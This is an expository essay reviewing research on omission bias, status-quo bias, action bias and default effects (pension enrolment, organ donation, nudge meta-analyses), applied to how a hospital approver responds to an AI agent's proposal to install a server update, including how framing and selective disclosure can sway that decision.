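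Twenty students ranked the four men by how bad each would feel on learning that the other shares would have earned him $1,200 more. They also ranked the people in four more stories with the same structure, about a flight that crashes, a biology course, a job transfer and a taxi that takes a shortcut. The figures are average ranks over all five stories, where 4 means the person feels least bad.

| | By doing nothing | By acting |
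|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the current state** | Paul: 3.4 | Henry: 1.5 |
| **Changes the current state** | Frank: 2.1 | George: 2.0 |

If people mainly regretted change, Henry, who acted to keep his old shares, should feel better than Frank, who did nothing and ended up with different ones. Fourteen students ranked Henry's position as worse in most of the stories, and four leaned the other way. On average, doing nothing improves a person's rank by about 1.0, and keeping the current state improves it by about 0.4. Paul has both advantages and ranks 1.4 better than George, who has neither. Frank and Henry have one each, and Frank ranks 0.6 better. These sums are rough because ranks only put people in order, but they suggest that the two preferences add up when inaction preserves the status quo, and that the preference for inaction outweighs the other by a smaller margin when they conflict.

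Henry and Frank both do worse than Paul. Ritov and Baron suggest this is because a person who has just had the chance to accept or refuse a change can easily imagine having given the other answer. Approvers are always in that position, because the agent has asked them to accept or refuse a change.

To study choices rather than predictions about other people's feelings, Ritov and Baron gave 50 students five problems, such as whether to repay a university loan with a larger share of their salary over fewer years or a smaller share over more. Each student first filled in one of the figures so that the two options were equally attractive. They then chose between the options in nine versions of every problem, pressing the space bar to do nothing and another key to act. In one version, option B was in force and would stay in force. In another, A was in force, but B would replace it unless the student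 objected. Doing nothing led to B in both versions, so a student who changed their answer between them must have been responding to which option was the status quo. Other pairs of versions kept the status quo the same and changed what would happen if the student did nothing.

Students gave conflicting answers in about a quarter of the pairs that tested for a preference for inaction, and 72% of those conflicts favoured doing nothing. Conflicts were about as common in the pairs that tested for a preference for the status quo, but only 51% favoured it, almost exactly what chance would produce. The preference for inaction was about the same whether the problem mentioned a current state (71%) or not (67%). Students preferred the status quo only in versions where they had to press a key for either option, and 62% of the conflicts in those versions favoured it.

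The 72% makes the effect sound larger than it is, because it leaves out the pairs in which students did not change their answer. In every 100 pairs, roughly 18 showed a shift towards inaction and 7 a shift away from it. Ritov and Baron had also made the options about equally attractive beforehand, which is when a small preference for inaction should matter most.

In the last experiment, 25 students learned that the current option would be replaced unless they objected. They let the change happen in 27% of cases where they had earlier preferred the current option, but objected in only 10% of cases where they had earlier preferred the new one. Calling one option the status quo made no reliable difference when students only had to adjust a figure until the options were equal, a task in which neither option involves acting. Ritov and Baron concluded that omission bias accounts for at least part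 of what others had called status-quo bias.

Later work gave the status quo a somewhat larger role. Baron and Ritov report that Schweitzer (1994), like them, found omission bias in choices where neither option was the status quo. He also found status-quo bias where neither option was an omission, which they mostly had not. Their own 1994 results were mixed. In one experiment, students rated decisions about a pension fund and a trade policy from −100 to 100. They gave higher ratings to options that would leave the interest or unemployment rate unchanged, by 8 points for pensions and 7 for unemployment.

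In another experiment, 89 students imagined taking medication for high cholesterol. When the pharmacy would keep supplying the current drug unless they asked their doctor to change it, 44% rated doing nothing above an equally effective change and 22% did the reverse. When they had to choose a drug either way, 30% favoured staying with the current one and 25% favoured switching, so there was no clear preference. In the first of these experiments, the ratings showed a preference for inaction on pensions but not on unemployment, and Baron and Ritov say they do not know what conditions produce it.

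The pension question also shows that a status quo can have more than one part. Leaving a server alone keeps the software the same, but the risk rises if attackers have just learned about the security hole. Someone who wants the hospital to stay as safe as it was last month therefore has a reason to install the update.

People may also treat the current state as evidence about the future, even when they have a forecast. In a follow-up to the 1994 vaccination questions, 29 students rated how likely they were to vaccinate against a flu that would kill 10 unvaccinated children in 10,000 in the coming year. The death rate for the current year varied between 5 and 15 in 10,000. Sixteen students were more willing to vaccinate when it was higher, and six of them explained that they took it as evidence about the coming year. An approver whose server has run for years without trouble may discount the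 agent's 5% in the same way. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the agent has already allowed for the server's record.

When the hospital's approver is asked "Shall I install it?", reluctance to act and attachment to the status quo both favour leaving the server unpatched. If the approver is told "It installs at 22:00 unless you stop it", reluctance to act favours the update, while attachment to the status quo still favours the unpatched server. The experiments suggest that reluctance to act is usually stronger, so more approvers are likely to accept the update under the 22:00 notice, even among those who read it carefully.

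Ritov and Baron thought the fairest arrangement was to require a decision either way. On the approver's screen, that could mean two equal buttons, "Install" and "Leave unpatched", and no way to dismiss the message without pressing one. Neither answer would then have the advantage of being an omission, although the 62% result suggests that a weak preference for the existing state might remain. The buttons also work only for approvers who open the message, since the server stays unpatched until someone presses one.

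All these experiments used students, imaginary decisions and small samples. To act, participants only had to press a key or say one sentence to a doctor, and nobody lost money or got ill. The experiments are good evidence that people can prefer inaction for its own sake, but weaker evidence of how much this preference affects professionals who know their field.

### Lung and intensive-care physicians

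For *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine*, Aberegg, Haponik and Terry (2005) posted a survey to 500 randomly chosen members of the American College of Chest Physicians, and 125 replied. Each doctor chose how to manage the patient in three cases. Each case had two versions, which gave the same facts about the patient but differed in what was already in place and in whether the doctor could keep it by doing nothing. Doctors received one version at random.

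Each case had a better and a worse answer, so the experiment could show whether the option of doing nothing led to mistakes. When doctors assessed a patient for a blood clot in the lungs, 71% chose the worse strategy when doing nothing would preserve the status quo, and 53% did when it would not. For septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, the figures were 50% and 29%. In a third case, about tube feeding, the difference was not significant (54% and 50%).

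If those averages are right, leaving the patient on the existing course added about one bad decision for every five or six doctors in the first two cases. But each group had only about 60 doctors, so each gap has a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points either way, and the result for blood clots was barely statistically significant. Three-quarters of the doctors who received the survey did not answer, and those who did may not be typical. Aberegg and colleagues changed the status quo and the possibility of inaction together, so their experiment, unlike the student experiments, cannot separate the two.

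Some of this caution may be sensible, more so on real wards than in questionnaires, because a colleague probably had a reason to start a treatment that is already under way.

In the randomized trial *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, physicians were much more likely to leave an existing plan for an appropriate alternative when the scenario offered several alternatives. The effect was larger in a scenario about opioids than in one about surgery. The investigators think this challenges the idea that extra choices make doctors keep the status quo, though they note that a longer list also gives doctors more ways to pick something new.

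In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's election figures, when the number of challengers rises from one to three, the office-holder's vote goes from about 1.4 times each rival's to about 1.9 times. But the office-holder's share of the total vote falls from 59% to 38.5%, because the vote is split among more candidates. An agent that offers three ways of patching a server might therefore win approval for one of them more often than an agent that offers only one, even if the approver is just as attached to the unpatched server. A hospital comparing approval rates could easily mistake the higher rate for better judgement by its staff.

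### The reversal test

An approver can check for status-quo bias without running an experiment, using a test that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006. It applies to any quantity that can go up or down. If someone thinks raising the quantity would be bad, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be bad too. Someone who rejects both changes is claiming that the present value is better than the values on either side, and Bostrom and Ord think that person should have to explain why. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect status-quo bias.

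Suppose the hospital installs each update 14 days after its release. Waiting gives other users time to find clashes, but it also gives attackers time to use the security hole that the update fixes. Suppose also that the yearly risk of an outage from a clash is 16% divided by the number of days waited, and that each day of waiting adds a quarter of a percentage point to the yearly risk of an outage from an attack. An agent proposes a wait of 10 days and the approver refuses. The reversal test is to ask the approver about a wait of 18 days.

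| Days of waiting | Risk from clashes | Risk from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| 14 | 1.1% | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 18 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 5.4% |

An approver who refuses both changes is right to refuse 18 days but wrong to refuse 10. The best wait is 8 days, with a total risk of 4%. Anyone who had this table could read off the answer without the test. The test is for approvers who don't know the figures but feel sure that both changes are bad.

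Bostrom and Ord argue that few values can be better than those on both sides, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. In this example, the only waits between 1 and 30 days that are better than both the waits four days shorter and four days longer are 7, 8, 9 and 10 days. If somebody had picked the current wait at random from those 30, the chance of getting one of those four would be 4 in 30, or about 13%.

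However, people rarely choose such things at random. If the IT department settled on 14 days after trying shorter and longer waits, the 13% does not apply, and refusing both changes may be sensible. Bostrom and Ord discuss the corresponding argument against enhancing human intelligence, which is that evolution has already tuned our brains. They accept that such an argument can meet the challenge, but only if it shows that the tuning served the right goal and that circumstances have not changed since. An approver could apply the same tests to the 14 days. A wait that made sense when attackers took a month to exploit a hole may be too long if they now take a week.

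A change can also cost more than it saves. If a day's outage costs £100,000, going from 14 days to 10 would save the hospital about £540 a year. If rewriting the schedule and retraining staff cost £5,000, the change would take more than nine years to pay for itself, and going to 18 days would be worse still. The approver should then refuse both changes, even though 14 days is not the best wait.

The size of the proposed changes also matters. In the same example, waits of 2 days and 26 days carry risks of 8.5% and 7.1%. Nearly everyone would refuse both, and rightly, since 14 days is much better than either. Refusing both changes is therefore weaker evidence of bias when the changes are large than when they are small. A proposer could exploit this by choosing numbers that make the same approver look reasonable or biased.

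Another objection draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's conservatism, the view that people have reason to keep valuable things because they exist, even if something slightly better could replace them. Someone who would rather keep an old hospital chapel than replace it with a finer one has not miscalculated. But this defence only covers things people value for their own sake, and people don't value a 14-day wait in that way.

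Bostrom and Ord offered a stronger version, the double reversal test, for people who say they have good reasons to refuse both changes. Suppose a staff shortage is about to lengthen the wait from 14 days to 18, and the hospital buys a testing tool that shortens it by four days, keeping it at 14. When the shortage ends a year later, the wait will fall to 10 days unless someone switches the tool off. An approver who earlier refused to cut the wait to 10 days should want to switch it off. If they would rather leave it running, they seem to think 10 days is better than 14, and it is hard to see why they refused it before.

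The cost of change can still explain part of the difference, because the hospital has already paid for the tool by the time the shortage ends. Omission bias is a more serious problem for the test. Refusing the agent's original proposal required no action, and neither does leaving the tool running, so an approver who dislikes acting would do both even with no view on whether 10 days is better than 14. To rule that out, the hospital would need a version of the test in which the tool's licence lapses at the end of the shortage unless the approver renews it. If renewal is free, an approver who renews has acted to get a 10-day wait, so a preference for inaction cannot explain the choice.

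## When doing nothing is described as the risky choice

A proposer who expects an approver to lean towards inaction can describe inaction as the danger. How well this works probably depends on the situation. Research on attitudes and social norms finds that people generally favour action, and Feldman and colleagues suggest that people lean towards doing nothing when acting could cause harm. If norm theory is right, people who are expected to act may do so even when acting doesn't improve their chances.

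### Goalkeepers and penalty kicks

In *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007) looked for this reversal in experts with a lot of money at stake. A penalty kick reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to choose between diving and staying in the centre at about the moment the kicker chooses a direction. The researchers collected 311 kicks from top leagues and championships, and three judges recorded where each ball went and what the goalkeeper did. The researchers dropped 25 kicks that missed the goal or on which the judges disagreed too much.

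| Goalkeeper's choice | Kicks | Saves | Save rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dived left | 141 | 20 | 14.2% |
| Dived right | 127 | 16 | 12.6% |
| Stayed in the centre | 18 | 6 | 33.3% |

Goalkeepers dived at 93.7% of the kicks, although those who stayed put had by far the best save rate. Bar-Eli and colleagues attribute this to a norm of diving. Because nearly all goalkeepers dive, one who concedes a goal while standing still seems not to have tried.

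They also questioned 32 of the 36 leading goalkeepers in Israel. Diving was the normal choice for 25 of them, and staying in the centre for seven. The answers about regret were less clear, because 17 goalkeepers rated conceding a goal as equally bad whether they dived or stood still, and 15 of those gave both the worst possible rating. Of the other 15, 11 would feel worse after standing still and four after diving, a split just short of statistical significance.

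The evidence that diving is a mistake is weaker than the save rates suggest. Goalkeepers stayed in the centre for only 18 kicks, so the true save rate for staying could be anywhere from about 16% to 56%. Ten of those 18 kicks went to the centre, compared with 29% of all kicks. The goalkeepers may have been lucky, or they may have stayed because something in the run-up showed where the kick would go. They saved six of the ten central kicks and none of the others. A goalkeeper who always stayed and saved 60% of central kicks would save about 17% overall if 29% of kicks were central. The same calculation gives about 12% for diving left and 11% for diving right. Staying then has an advantage of five or six percentage points, but that estimate still depends on the results of ten kicks.

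Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledge that if goalkeepers always stayed in the centre, kickers would aim for the sides and staying would stop being the best choice. In game theory, players in a mixed-strategy equilibrium vary their choices so that neither can gain by changing, and every option the goalkeeper uses should be equally good. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose found in 2002 that players' choices fitted this model. But goalkeepers in their data stayed in the centre for only about 2% of kicks, so Bar-Eli and colleagues argue that the finding is almost entirely about left and right. *Should I stay or should I go?* reanalyses both sets of kicks along with 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga, and rejects the claim of action bias.

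The penalty data are therefore good evidence that a norm of acting exists, but only fair evidence that it leads goalkeepers to concede more goals. An approver can face a similar norm. In a hospital that always installs updates on the day of release, the person who holds one back will have to explain why.

In *Normality dimensions and action-effect*, Gilad Feldman separates three kinds of normality: what a person has usually done, what the situation leads people to expect, and what other people do. He ran three exploratory experiments with 213, 300 and 303 participants, then a preregistered one with 403, and found that each kind had its own effect on regret. Feldman and colleagues describe the effects as additive. A message reading "You approved the last six updates, and the other hospitals in the region have installed this one" appeals both to the approver's past behavior and to what others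 do. It also contains some evidence that the update works, so an approver has a fair reason to give it weight.

Earlier decisions can make people more or less likely to act later. Feldman and colleagues describe action inertia, in which people who agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one, and inaction inertia, in which people who passed up an attractive opportunity tend to pass up a less attractive one later. An approver who skipped an update last month may therefore find it easier to skip this one, regardless of the message's wording.

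### After something has gone wrong

Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, varied earlier outcomes to change what people expected. In their first experiment, 165 students read about two football coaches, Steenland and Straathof. Steenland brings in three new players for Sunday's match, and Straathof keeps the same team. Both teams lose 3–0, and the students said which coach feels more regret. One group read that both teams had won their previous match 4–0, another that both had lost it 4–0, and a third read nothing about it.

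The team repeated the question in two more of its four experiments. Across the three, 130 students answered each version.

| Previous match | More regret for the coach who changed the team | More regret for the coach who kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams won | 91% | 9% |
| No information | 78% | 22% |
| Both teams lost | 31% | 69% |

Responsibility seems to explain the reversal. In the second experiment, 75 students rated each coach's responsibility for the defeat from 1 to 7. After a previous win, the coach who changed the team scored 4.6 and the one who kept it 2.9. After a previous loss, the ratings were 3.2 and 5.2, respectively. Once Zeelenberg and colleagues took these ratings into account, the result of the previous match no longer helped to predict regret.

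A bad result has this effect only if it is informative. In the third experiment, 100 students read about two amateur teams that had just lost heavily, either to another amateur team or to a leading professional one. One coach then changed his players and the other did not, and both teams lost their next match to amateurs. When the first loss was to amateurs, 38 of 50 students expected more regret from the coach who had changed nothing. When it was to professionals, only 27 of 50 did, because losing to a much stronger team had given the coach little reason to change his players.

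An approver has a valid reason to reconsider leaving security holes open if attackers got into the hospital through one last month, but an outage caused by a failed disk has no bearing on the update. A proposer can still begin with "After last month's outage", and an approver who doesn't know the cause may well assume the outage is relevant to the update. The students had an easier task because the story told them who the opponents were.

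These experiments measured how much regret students expected other people to feel in stories where both choices ended in defeat. They didn't measure whether anyone would choose differently, although that is plausible because Connolly and Reb found that expected regret is associated with vaccination intentions. The reversal appeared consistently within the paper, but no independent team seems to have repeated the coach experiments.

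In the best-known claim about regretting inaction, Gilovich and Medvec argued in the 1990s that people looking back over their lives mostly regret what they did not do. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, by Yeung and Feldman in 2022. They found the pattern in three studies, with weaker effects, and failed to find it in another. Even if the pattern holds, it concerns regret over a lifetime, so it is poor evidence about an approver who will know within weeks whether the server went down.

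### A duty to act

Some people have less excuse for doing nothing because of their position. In *Do no harm*, Baron (1996) notes that a doctor is expected to look at a patient's blood-test results before filing them, but another doctor who happens to see them lying on a table is not. Baron treats this responsibility as a kind of promise, since the patient's own doctor agreed to take on the role.

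Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, ran three experiments that varied whether the people in a story were friends or strangers, or whether one was the other's superior. Participants judged both a harmful omission, such as withholding the truth, and an equivalent act, such as lying. They judged the acts worse, and the gap was larger in roles that carried little responsibility.

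One of their stories concerns somebody who sells a car without mentioning a possible fault. As Baron describes the results, participants thought the seller's silence was worse if the buyer was a friend than if the buyer was a stranger. An outright lie was almost equally bad in both cases, so friendship narrowed the gap between lying and silence by making silence worse. Haidt, in *Moral Psychology*, an annotated list of his papers, goes further and says that the difference "goes away" when the role requires someone to look after the victim's interests. The paper's own summary reports only that the gap was larger in the low-responsibility roles, so the more cautious reading is that a duty shrinks it.

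An approver whose job is to keep the server running resembles the patient's own doctor. Reminding that person of their responsibility could therefore reduce omission bias without exaggerating the risk. It need not produce action bias either. Haidt and Baron suggest that people judging high-responsibility roles focus on outcomes rather than on prohibitions. Someone who cares about outcomes should reject an update that is riskier than leaving the server alone.

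The duty also has limits. Baron argues that people have reason to respect lines of authority, because stepping into another person's area weakens the shared understanding of who decides what. On this view, an approver may be right to leave a neighbouring department's server alone, even if patching it would help, unless the danger outweighs the harm to that understanding. The warning "You will be responsible if this server is attacked" is misleading unless the person being warned is in charge of the server.

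A more recent experiment suggests that seniority increases blame even when somebody else decides. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, asked 209 people online about a technician and a manager whose company switches to a cheaper spare part that increases emissions. The manager makes the decision in one version and the technician in another. Participants blamed the manager more than the technician in both versions, and blamed the manager about equally whoever had decided. When the technician decided, they saw the two men as equally responsible for causing the harm, so causation does not explain the difference in blame.

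When the part reduced emissions, the technician got more praise than the manager. The experiment did not compare acts with omissions, and an AI agent is not a junior colleague. But if people treat the agent like one, a hospital manager who lets it decide would keep most of the blame for a bad result and get little of the credit for a good one.

### Wanting credit for a change

People may also act because they want to have made a difference, such as an improvement they can point to afterwards. Anthony Patt and Richard Zeckhauser argued this in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions* (2000), using surveys about hypothetical environmental choices. When respondents could help one of two sites, they tended to prefer improving one to preventing the other from getting worse, even when the final outcomes were equivalent.

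A warning about inaction is a poor fit for an approver's desire for credit. A security update mostly prevents attacks, and nobody sees an attack that didn't happen. An approver who wants credit might prefer an update that makes the server faster to one that closes a security hole, even if closing the hole is worth more. "Waiting is dangerous" appeals instead to the fear of blame, which is likely to be stronger if something has gone wrong recently.

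Bar-Eli and colleagues make a similar conjecture about governments and central banks. When the economy has been doing badly, policymakers who change something can at least say they tried, while those who change nothing look negligent if the trouble continues. When the economy has been doing well, any change they make will be blamed for a downturn. They don't test this conjecture, but it fits the coach experiments closely.

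### Rewording only the refusal

A norm, a recent failure, a duty and a wish for credit are all part of the approver's circumstances, and a proposer may change none of them by writing "waiting is the risky choice". To measure the effect of that sentence alone, an experiment has to keep the proposal, the facts and the default the same and reword only the alternative.

Enhanced active choice comes close to describing inaction as the risky choice. Punam Keller, Bari Harlam, George Loewenstein and Kevin Volpp proposed it in *Enhanced Active Choice* (2011). In a plain active choice, people must pick yes or no before they can continue. The enhanced version also states the disadvantage of refusing in the "no" option, so somebody who declines a flu vaccine must select a statement accepting a greater risk of flu. Keller and colleagues tested it on flu vaccination and automatic prescription refills,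 and reported that more people agreed than when they had to opt in.

An opt-in request, however, lets people agree or say nothing, while both plain and enhanced active choice require an answer. Comparing enhanced active choice with opting in therefore mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of having to answer. Comparing it with plain active choice isolates the effect of the wording, but that effect could have more than one cause. Some people may learn from the "no" option that refusing has a downside, while others may already know this and dislike having to acknowledge it.

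On the hospital approver's screen, the plain version has two buttons, "Install" and "Leave unpatched". The enhanced version might read "Install and close the security hole" and "Leave unpatched and accept a 5% risk of a day's outage". Both labels are true, but the first includes only a benefit and the second only a risk. A balanced version would read "Install and accept a 2% risk of a day's outage" and "Leave unpatched and accept a 5% risk of a day's outage". This discloses the risk of inaction just as clearly and lets the approver compare the two figures.

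### Disclosure and selective emphasis

Omitting a figure can lead an approver to the wrong decision even when every sentence in the message is true. Suppose again that a day's outage costs £100,000 and the approver treats any risk the message leaves out as zero.

| What the message says | What installing appears to be worth |
|---|---|
| "Installing carries a 2% risk of a day's outage" | A loss of £2,000 |
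| "Leaving the server unpatched carries a 5% risk of a day's outage" | A gain of £5,000 |
| Both sentences | A gain of £3,000 |

The update saves more than it costs if the installation takes £1,000 of staff time, but not if it takes £4,000. An approver who reads only the first sentence will wrongly refuse it at the lower cost, and one who reads only the second will wrongly accept it at the higher cost.

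The sentence about the 5% therefore completes a message that already gives the 2%. If the message leaves out the 2%, the approver doesn't see the risk of installing and may conclude that the update has none. Whether a warning about inaction is honest disclosure depends less on the warning than on the information the proposer gives with it.

The message can also compare the proposal with the wrong alternative. The 5% is the risk of leaving the server unpatched for the whole period, but the approver may only want to wait a week. If that risk is spread evenly over four weeks, installing next week carries a total risk of about 3.25%, compared with 2% for installing tonight and 5% for never installing. "Waiting carries a 5% risk" makes a short delay sound as bad as a permanent refusal. An honest message has to name the period, as in "Each week of delay adds about 1.25 percentage points to the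 risk of an outage".

Even when both figures are on the screen, a headline about the 5% could correct approvers who give too little weight to harm from inaction, but it could also make unbiased approvers too willing to act. Emphasising the 5% would make sense if every approver had the same bias and the proposer's plan were always the better one. In the vaccination studies, however, many people showed no reluctance to act. The headline could also win approval for an update that carried an 8% risk, since the 5% figure would still be true. Giving the two figures equal prominence doesn't remove omission bias, but it doesn't favour the proposer either.

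### Delay as the danger in decisions about AI

People can argue that delay will cost lives both when they want a hospital to adopt an AI system and when they want a law to restrict such systems. No survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of this wording, so how much it changes people's views on adopting or regulating AI is unknown. Polls that ask whether AI is moving too fast or too slowly cannot settle this, because they measure opinions people already hold about the pace.

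A suitable experiment would need at least three versions of one proposal, all with the same rule for what happens if nobody decides. Two would give the same facts about both risks, but one headline would feature the risk of delay and the other the risk of going ahead. Any difference in approval between them would come from emphasis. The third would keep the headline about delay and leave out the risk of going ahead, which would show how much more a proposer gains by hiding that risk. If about half the respondents approved the proposal to begin with, detecting a shift of five percentage points would take roughly 1,600 people per version, or 4,800 in all.

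## Defaults in the field

A change of default, unlike a change of wording, also affects people who never answer, who are the majority in many real decisions. Employers and governments have changed defaults for pensions, medical consent and energy contracts, so the evidence comes from choices with real consequences as well as from questionnaires.

### Pension enrolment

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that began in April 1998 to enrol new employees automatically in its 401(k), a pension plan funded by deductions from pay, unless they declined. Previously, employees had to sign up. By default, the company put 3% of their pay in a money market fund, a safe investment with low returns, but employees could change the contribution or the fund.

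Among people who had worked there for 3 to 15 months, 37% of those hired in the year before the change had joined the plan, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after. About 61% of participants hired after the change kept both default settings, a combination that about 1% of earlier participants had chosen.

| Of every 100 new employees | Sign-up required | Automatic enrolment |
|---|---|---|
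| Outside the plan | 63 | 14 |
| In the plan, with the default settings | Fewer than 1 | 52 |
| In the plan, with other settings | 37 | 34 |

The number of people who chose their own settings hardly changed, so nearly all the extra participants kept the company's default settings. Madrian and Shea compared employees hired a year apart, without random assignment, but it is hard to think of another change in one year that would raise participation by 49 percentage points.

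Chicago Booth's *Savings in America* points out that many employees who kept the default contribution also missed part of the company's matching contribution. After an employee's first year, the company paid in 50 cents for each dollar the employee contributed, up to 6% of pay. Someone earning $40,000 who stayed at the 3% default therefore received $600 a year from the company, instead of the $1,200 they would have received at 6%.

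A default for an AI agent's plan can include settings too. If the hospital's notice reads "The update installs at 22:00, without a backup, unless you change this", most updates will probably go in without a backup, but that doesn't mean the approvers considered backups and decided against them.

### Consent to organ donation and actual donors

In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries where people are organ donors only if they register (explicit consent) with countries where people are donors unless they object (presumed consent). In the four explicit-consent countries, the share of people who counted as consenting ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands. In the presumed-consent countries, it was 86% in Sweden and at least 98% in each of the others. The Dutch figure came after a campaign that sent more than 12 million letters in a country of 15.8 million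 people.

People often mistake these figures for donation rates. Collins describes this mistake in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?* and notes that even Daniel Kahneman misinterpreted the research. Under presumed consent, a person who has never thought about donation counts as consenting, but doctors might still not remove their organs when they die.

Johnson and Goldstein therefore also analysed the number of deceased donors per million people from 1991 to 2001, controlling for religion, education and transplant facilities. Presumed consent raised the estimate from 14.1 to 16.4, an increase of 16%. Another team, whose sample included more Eastern European countries, estimated a rise from 10.8 to 16.9, or 56%.

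| | Explicit consent | Presumed consent |
|---|---|---|
| People who count as consenting (average of countries) | 15% | 98% |
| Donors per million people (Johnson and Goldstein) | 14.1 | 16.4 |
| Donors per million people (the other team) | 10.8 | 16.9 |

The share of people consenting is more than six times as high under presumed consent, but the number of donors is between 1.2 and 1.6 times as high. In most countries, families can refuse donation regardless of the law, and doctors may hesitate to rely on consent that nobody expressed. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many and stresses investment in transplant hospitals and staff. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than the pension study, because countries with presumed consent may differ from the others in ways the statistical controls miss.

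Something similar could happen with a veto rule for updates. The agent could record an approval whenever nobody objected, while the night-shift engineer refuses to restart a server because no one has confirmed the plan. A hospital that counted approvals would overestimate how many of its servers were patched.

### How large the average effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons between an opt-out rule, which includes people unless they decline, and an opt-in rule, which leaves them out unless they agree. The comparisons covered 73,675 people, more than half of them in one trial with German energy customers. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. For yes-or-no outcomes, opt-out rules raised uptake by 27 percentage points on average.

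Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten no clear effect and two a clear negative effect. Defaults worked better for consumer choices and worse for environmental ones, but measured differences between the comparisons explained only a small part of the variation in results.

The team's main test for unpublished results suggested that the missing studies had larger effects than the published ones, and adding estimates for them raised the average effect to 0.80. Publication bias usually works in the opposite direction, but the test works poorly when studies differ this much, so the average could still be inflated.

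Most of the argument about inflated results concerns nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. Defaults are one kind of nudge, and reminders and clearer labels are others. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. They corrected for publication bias by combining several models of how journals select results, giving more weight to those that predicted the data well, and the average fell to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used another correction and got an average of about zero.

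The table shows the uptake these averages would produce if half of people would otherwise have said yes. The "Structure" category in the Mertens data includes defaults, along with other changes to the options and the effort they require.

| Estimate | d | Uptake, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults, uncorrected (Jachimowicz and colleagues) | 0.68 | 81% |
| All nudges, uncorrected (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.43 | 71% |
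| All nudges, corrected (Maier and colleagues) | 0.04 | 52% |
| Structure, corrected, using all results (Maier and colleagues) | 0.12 | 56% |
| Structure, corrected, using only each study's most precise result (Maier and colleagues) | 0.23 | 61% |

Maier and colleagues found evidence that nudges that gave people information had an average effect of zero. They called the evidence undecided for nudges that changed the structure of the choice, with intervals that ran from zero to 0.43 or 0.49, depending on which results they used.

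Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero can hide many real effects. Using the same model as Maier and colleagues, it estimates that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.3. If they follow a bell curve, about 30% of nudges have a true effect above 0.2 and about 45% have an effect in the wrong direction, yet only 9% of the published effects are negative. Either researchers left many failures unpublished, or the true effects don't follow a bell curve, with most of them slightly positive and a few large. Replication Index argues that the data cannot distinguish these possibilities.

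This is a good objection to the claim that nudges never work, but Maier and colleagues wrote that some nudges might be effective even where the average effect was zero. Replication Index also calculates the average of the positive effects alone, which is 0.26 under the same model. A hospital can't use that figure to predict the effect of a new default, because it can't know beforehand whether its default will be among the successes.

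Averages also depend on the effect sizes that go into them. One study in the Mertens data found d = 3.08 for larger portions in a cafeteria, a far larger effect than almost any other nudge had. Replication Index traced this to the way the study measured eating. Customers who finished their main course all got the same score, so scores varied little, and dividing by that small variation inflated d. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

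Trials run by government nudge units avoid much of the problem of publication bias, because the units keep records of all their trials, including the ones that failed. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* reports that DellaVigna and Linos (2022) found an average effect of 8.7 percentage points for nudges in academic journals and 1.4 for those run by nudge units. Publication bias may explain much of the gap. However, nudge units mostly test letters, emails and reminders, so the 1.4-point average is poor evidence of what happens when an organisation changes the default.

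The dispute continues. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) adjusted for publication bias in research on climate-related behaviour and found no evidence of an effect.

For defaults, an average gain of roughly 10 to 25 percentage points over an opt-in rule seems credible. The corrected averages for structure are 6 to 11 points, but they include changes that are probably weaker than defaults. The uncorrected figure of 27 points is probably somewhat too high. The gain from a single new default could fall well above or below this range. Gains can be far larger when most people never answer, as in the pension plan, and close to zero when people consider the choice carefully.

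In four experiments, White and colleagues (2021, *The Limits of Defaults*) found that defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. More updates should therefore go through when the notice reaches the approver at 21:55 than when it arrives at noon, even if the approver reads it in both cases.

### Why people keep the default

Researchers usually give three explanations for default effects. Keeping the default takes less effort, people may read it as a recommendation, and they may treat it as the reference point for judging the alternatives. Under the last explanation, someone registered as a donor by default would see leaving the register as a loss, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

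Johnson and Goldstein tested the first explanation in an online experiment with 161 people, who could change their donor status with a single click. Only 42% agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, compared with 82% when they had to opt out. Because switching took so little effort, most of that 40-point gap must come from something other than effort. The gap in average consent between the two groups of countries was larger, at about 82 points. Johnson and Goldstein suggested that this was because people in those countries had to fill in forms, make phone calls or send letters to change their status.

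A third group in the experiment had to choose without any default, and 79% agreed to donate. Most people were apparently willing when asked directly, but the opt-in default kept many of them from agreeing.

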